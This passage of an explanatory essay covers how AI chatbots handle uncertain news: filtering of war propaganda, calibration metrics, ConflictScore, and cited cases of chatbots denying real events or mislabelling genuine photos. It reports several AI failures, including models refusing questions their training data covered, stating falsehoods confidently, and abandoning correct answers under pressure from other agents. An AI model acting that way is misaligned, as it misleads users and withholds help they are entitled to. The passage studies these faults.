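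This objection is strongest against removing pages, because no later step can recover the nurse's post. It is a weaker argument for leaving the data alone, because existing filters already exclude posts like hers. Her post would fail TildeOpen's length rule if it had fewer than 50 words, while the fabricated article would pass. An unweighted training set also favors whoever publishes the most copies, which in a war is often a government.

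Counting independent witnesses is the best reply, because it can help people without standing. Suppose a ministry is 80% reliable and four residents who don't know one another are each only 60% reliable. Under the same assumptions as before, the odds favor the residents' account by about 1.3 to 1. If the developer counts a thousand reprints of the ministry's statement as separate witnesses, the four residents cannot outweigh them. In practice, though, a propagandist can invent four residents, and software may not be able to tell them from real ones without photographs or other evidence.

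Developers could also give more weight to pictures whose credentials include a signed time and place, without lowering the weight of unsigned pictures. This would only partly protect the nurse, because if most institutions sign their pictures, hers will still count for less by comparison.

Whoever chooses which sources to exclude will always have some power over what a model learns, but some exclusions are easier to challenge than others. A developer can exclude a specific website, cite evidence that it invented stories, and restore it if the evidence turns out to be wrong. A rule excluding all Russian pages about war gives an honest writer no specific accusation to dispute. If developers published the list of sites they removed and archived the pages, historians from different countries could check what was left out of the training data.

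## How models should express doubt about recent events

Even careful filtering will leave some false reports in the training data, so an assistant that answers a question about Port Maren also has to say how good its evidence is. Developers can check part of this by comparing how confident a model is with how often it is right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record. Of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be true. The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities as the average squared gap between each one and the outcome:

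$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two models estimate the probability that each of the same 100 reports of attacks is true, and 90 of the reports are true. Of the 100 reports, 90 concern well-covered events and 10 concern places like Port Maren. Model A gives every report a 90% probability, while model B gives the two groups different probabilities.

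| Reports | True | Model A's probability | Model A's Brier score | Model B's probability | Model B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on well-covered events | 87 | 90% | 0.037 | 96.7% | 0.032 |
| 10 on poorly covered events | 3 | 90% | 0.57 | 30% | 0.21 |
| All 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.09 | 90% on average | 0.05 |

Across all 100 reports, both models are perfectly calibrated. But model A is badly wrong about the obscure events, and a developer who checked only the overall figure would miss this.

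### Why repetition makes a model confident

Training pushes a model toward model A's mistake. In the Port Maren example, forty copies against three reports would give the hospital a probability of 93%, which is a good estimate of what the next article will say but not of what happened. The squared error on this question is 0.86, much worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%.

Asking the model repeatedly wouldn't reveal the problem. Some developers treat agreement among repeated answers as a sign of confidence, but if each answer has a 93% chance of naming the hospital, there is about an 85% chance that at least nine out of ten answers would name it.

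Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be misleading even when the answers are right. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-30B on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

They then tested whether a model holds a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and calculated

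$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat p_0$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $\hat p_i$ is how often it answers related question $i$ correctly. A model that always gets the main answer right, but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, scores 0.6.

In all four models tested, accuracy under pressure fell less for facts with high scores. When another agent contradicted or distracted Qwen3, its accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top-scoring 35% of facts and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%. Both drops are much smaller than the fall to 33.8% in the first experiment, so that result isn't typical. Asking models to reconsider their answers usually reduced the loss of accuracy, while asking them to reason step by step sometimes increased it.

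The score would be hard to use for news because it requires the correct answers, which nobody has while an event is still unclear. A version that checked only whether related answers are consistent might give the Port Maren story a high score, because the copied articles also give the same street, hospital name and number of dead.

Xu and colleagues also taught a model 100 new facts by training it to give the same answer whatever text came with the question. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 31% to 33% for more ordinary training. However, they warn that the method could make a model retain false information when someone offers contrary evidence. That would be a serious problem for recent events, where first reports are often wrong.

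### One death toll in four forms

A percentage from the model is therefore a poor way to express doubt about a recent event. An answer would be more useful if it described what kind of evidence exists. The table gives the Port Maren death toll in four forms.

| State of the evidence | What an assistant could write | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Established | "The strike on the hospital killed forty people." | Independent evidence of the deaths, such as a checked list of names |
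| Attributed to a named party | "The health ministry says the strike killed forty people. I found no independent confirmation." | A statement that the assistant can trace to the ministry |
| Disputed on evidence | "A page from the hospital's register lists forty deaths, but a reporter who visited found the building undamaged." | Real evidence on each side |
| Outside the model's knowledge | "I have no reliable information about this strike. It may have happened after my training data ends." | No usable account in the weights or in a search |

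Independent accounts can justify stating a claim as fact instead of attributing it to a source, especially if the accounts contain details that outsiders can check. For example, the Human Rights Activists News Agency compiled a 1,350-page record, with names, of the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026. Researchers can check individual names for errors, which they couldn't do if they had only a total.

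A denial by someone with a reason to lie adds a second attributed statement, but it doesn't make a claim disputed on evidence. A dispute ends when new evidence explains away one side's case, for instance if an archivist shows that the register page it relies on is a forgery. A claim can also become less well supported, as when several apparently independent reports turn out to rest on one official's word.

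Some parts of a report can be more certain than others. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) states as fact that US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, but attributes the toll of around 170 dead to the Iranian authorities. An assistant would cast doubt on a real strike if it attributed the whole account to those authorities, but if it gave the toll without its source, readers wouldn't know that the figure came from a party to the war.

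Models also have difficulty identifying what lies outside their knowledge, because their stated cutoffs are only approximate. Some models are too cautious. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 about the "most recent" events of various kinds, such as the last Summer Olympics. The models invented an answer only 5% of the time, but they declined to answer 54% of the questions, even though their training data covered such events.

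### Omission and false balance

Cautious wording can mislead when the evidence is clear. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* with HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event comes with a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or movement has promoted. The researchers asked five mid-sized models about every event in 11 formats, such as textbook passages and social media posts. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

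Between 10.6% (Grok 3 mini) and 31.6% (Mistral 7B) of answers failed this test when the prompts were neutral, and between 80.7% and 96.9% failed when the prompts asked for the revisionist version. The second kind of prompt, like CivilNet's instructions to argue for false claims about Armenia, mostly measures whether a model follows instructions.

In the neutral failures, models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright (at most 4.2% of failures). More often they left out or softened the worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures. Grok 3 mini more often presented the two accounts as equally valid. This mistake, called false balance, made up 44.7% of its failures, or roughly 5% of all its answers.

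Those rates are probably too high. Some prompts asked for arguments on both sides of a debate, and an answer that supplied them could count as false balance. Many of the answers marked as failures were mostly factual, including about a quarter of those by Qwen3-32B. No historians helped write the reference accounts, although human raters agreed with the judging models on 86% of a small sample.

*ConflictScore* measures the opposite fault, which is ignoring disagreement among retrieved documents. Software splits an answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. For each claim it then calculates

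$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|},$$

where $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones. The average over all claims is the answer's score, and lower is better. Applied to a search that returns forty copies of the hospital story and three reports from the warehouse, the formula gives these results:

| Claim in the answer | Documents for | Documents against | Score |
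|---|---|---|---|
| "The missile hit the hospital." | 40 | 3 | 0.07 |
| "The missile hit the warehouse." | 3 | 40 | 0.93 |
| "Some reports say it hit the hospital, and others say the warehouse." | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The method gives the evenly balanced sentence a perfect score, because it counts partial support as support, and gives the true sentence the worst score. The paper acknowledges that the method treats all sources as equally reliable and suggests weighting them.

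Researchers had three models write short reports from conflicting pages and found that telling them to hedge made little difference to their scores. A simpler version of the score counts the share of claims on which the documents conflict. With detailed instructions to hedge and attribute, that share fell only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because it can split "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two one-sided claims and penalize both. A model could therefore attribute its claims as instructed and still get a worse score.

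### Real events that chatbots denied

Chatbots have also made false statements by doubting true reports. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the answer began, "That didn't happen." Perplexity's answer suggested that any such claims "likely originate from misinformation". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

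Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it.

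Both explanations can be right, since the cutoff matters only when a chatbot doesn't search. But neither justifies the denial. A model with no information about January 2026 had no evidence that Maduro was still free, so it should have answered that it lacked the information.

Most of the documented mistakes about genuine pictures involve Grok, perhaps because its answers are public. In August 2025 it misidentified an AFP photograph of a starving nine-year-old in Gaza City as a 2018 picture of a Yemeni child. The Sun (Malaysia) reports that users challenged the answer and that Grok later repeated it. DW describes a similar case, in which Grok misidentified a girl begging for food in Gaza as a Yazidi girl in Iraq and gave the date of the photograph as August 10, 2014.

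In March 2026, Grok confidently labelled a real photograph of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as AI-made and misidentified video of the same fire as footage from Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). That month it also called a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a "deepfake", citing "static coffee levels". Nilsson-Julien's *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (2026) reports that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit and that sharper copies of the video show a receipt dated 2026.

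Grok's answers also varied from one user to the next. NDTV quotes one reply that called a Netanyahu clip from the same week "satirical AI-generated content" and another that called it "authentic". Even a low error rate produces many wrong answers when a chatbot replies so often. DFRLab counted 312 replies by Grok to questions about a single AI-made video of a destroyed airport in June 2025. If 5% had been wrong, Grok would have posted about 16 wrong verdicts on that video.

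### The dispute over hedging

People who fear that models will state falsehoods confidently want them to express more doubt, and good examples support their view. According to the NewsGuard analysis on RTP's website, Perplexity's automated account on X wrote during the Israel-Iran conflict of June 2025 that "multiple credible reports" confirmed a false story about Chinese cargo planes. An attributed answer would have named those reports, and readers could then have checked whether they shared a source.

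Alimardani and Rigot worry that doubt can undermine genuine evidence. After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was real. As fakes become more convincing, genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss, and researchers call the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend". Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation can work even if it is later disproved, because it only has to "create an interval of doubt".

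Their article is about people and AI-made images, but the concern also applies to how chatbots word their answers. An assistant that told everyone "this image may be AI-generated" in the days after the burials would have helped those who wanted to dismiss the photograph. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, as saying of the Netanyahu rumors that the risk "cuts both ways".

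The disagreement depends partly on whether a warning can lower belief in false claims without also lowering belief in true ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, using 240 false and 40 true claims about events after October 2023. They briefed models on common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear, and asked them to rate how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

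On claims for which Gemini 2.5 Flash reported having no factual basis, the briefing alone lowered average belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower belief in false ones. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false, the gap between average belief in true and false claims grew to 1.96 points, compared with 0.88 with no briefing. The full briefing didn't significantly improve the average judgment of 749 American adults, though it helped them with unfamiliar claims.

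The result suggests that the wording of a warning matters a lot, but the test may have been easier than real news. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the briefing may have helped models recognize GPT-4o's style. A false report from Port Maren in the dry style of a news agency would contain few persuasion tactics for models to notice.

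I think the two sides mostly object to different kinds of doubt. "This may be fake" could be said of any picture and gives the reader nothing to check. Readers can check a specific claim, such as "The earliest copy of this video dates from 2020," by looking for other copies. An assistant should state any specific reason it has for doubt. Otherwise, it should say that it can't verify the picture, without suggesting that someone faked it.

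An answer that expresses doubt can still be too vague. Diesbach, a researcher quoted by Al-Monitor (2025), says one might expect a reply that a photograph could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with famine. This is reasonable if the picture is the only evidence. But when a news agency has published the photographer's name, the place and the date, an assistant should find and report them.

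### What search and training can fix

Search solves part of the problem. With search, ChatGPT went from denying Maduro's capture to answering correctly, and some chatbots in Full Fact's tests corrected their answers once a fact check appeared. But search helps only if the chatbot uses it, and in a data void it may return only the false report.

A model also can't tell which of the four forms to use just by finding pages. *ConflictScore* cites earlier research in which a quarter of questions brought up contradictory pages even though the questions were clear. In the paper's own tests, models answered again after being told which of their claims conflicted with the retrieved pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of its wrong answers where the pages conflicted and changed only 2.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling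 chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal too.

Developers can also train a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks good evidence. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Silence Is Golden* with TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date. In one example, GPT-4o was asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 and named a husband, although the right response was that there was no answer.

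Training a small model to imitate good answers made it overconfident. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, improved its detection of unanswerable questions by 20% but carried a similar risk of overconfidence. The scoring may partly explain this risk. Apart from a small formatting bonus, an exactly right answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and a mistake earned nothing. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, and the question is otherwise unanswerable, guessing earns $2p$ on average and abstaining earns $1-p$. Guessing therefore earns more whenever $p$ is above one-third. That is a low threshold for stating how many people died in a missile strike, and a developer could raise it by subtracting points for wrong answers.

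None of the three studies shows that training a model to abstain works on news. TimeQA isn't a test of breaking news, and Xu and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time. Guo and colleagues used claims about recent events, but they changed the prompt rather than the model's training.

A test on news would need questions whose correct answers change as evidence arrives. On the night of the Port Maren strike, "the ministry says forty people died" might be the best answer, and a month later it might be badly out of date. Fact-checkers' archives could supply many examples with dates, since Guo and colleagues drew on a database of 214,646 checked claims. But fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so a model trained only on their work might learn to dismiss any unfamiliar claim. The training questions would also have to include surprising events that really happened,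 such as Maduro's capture.
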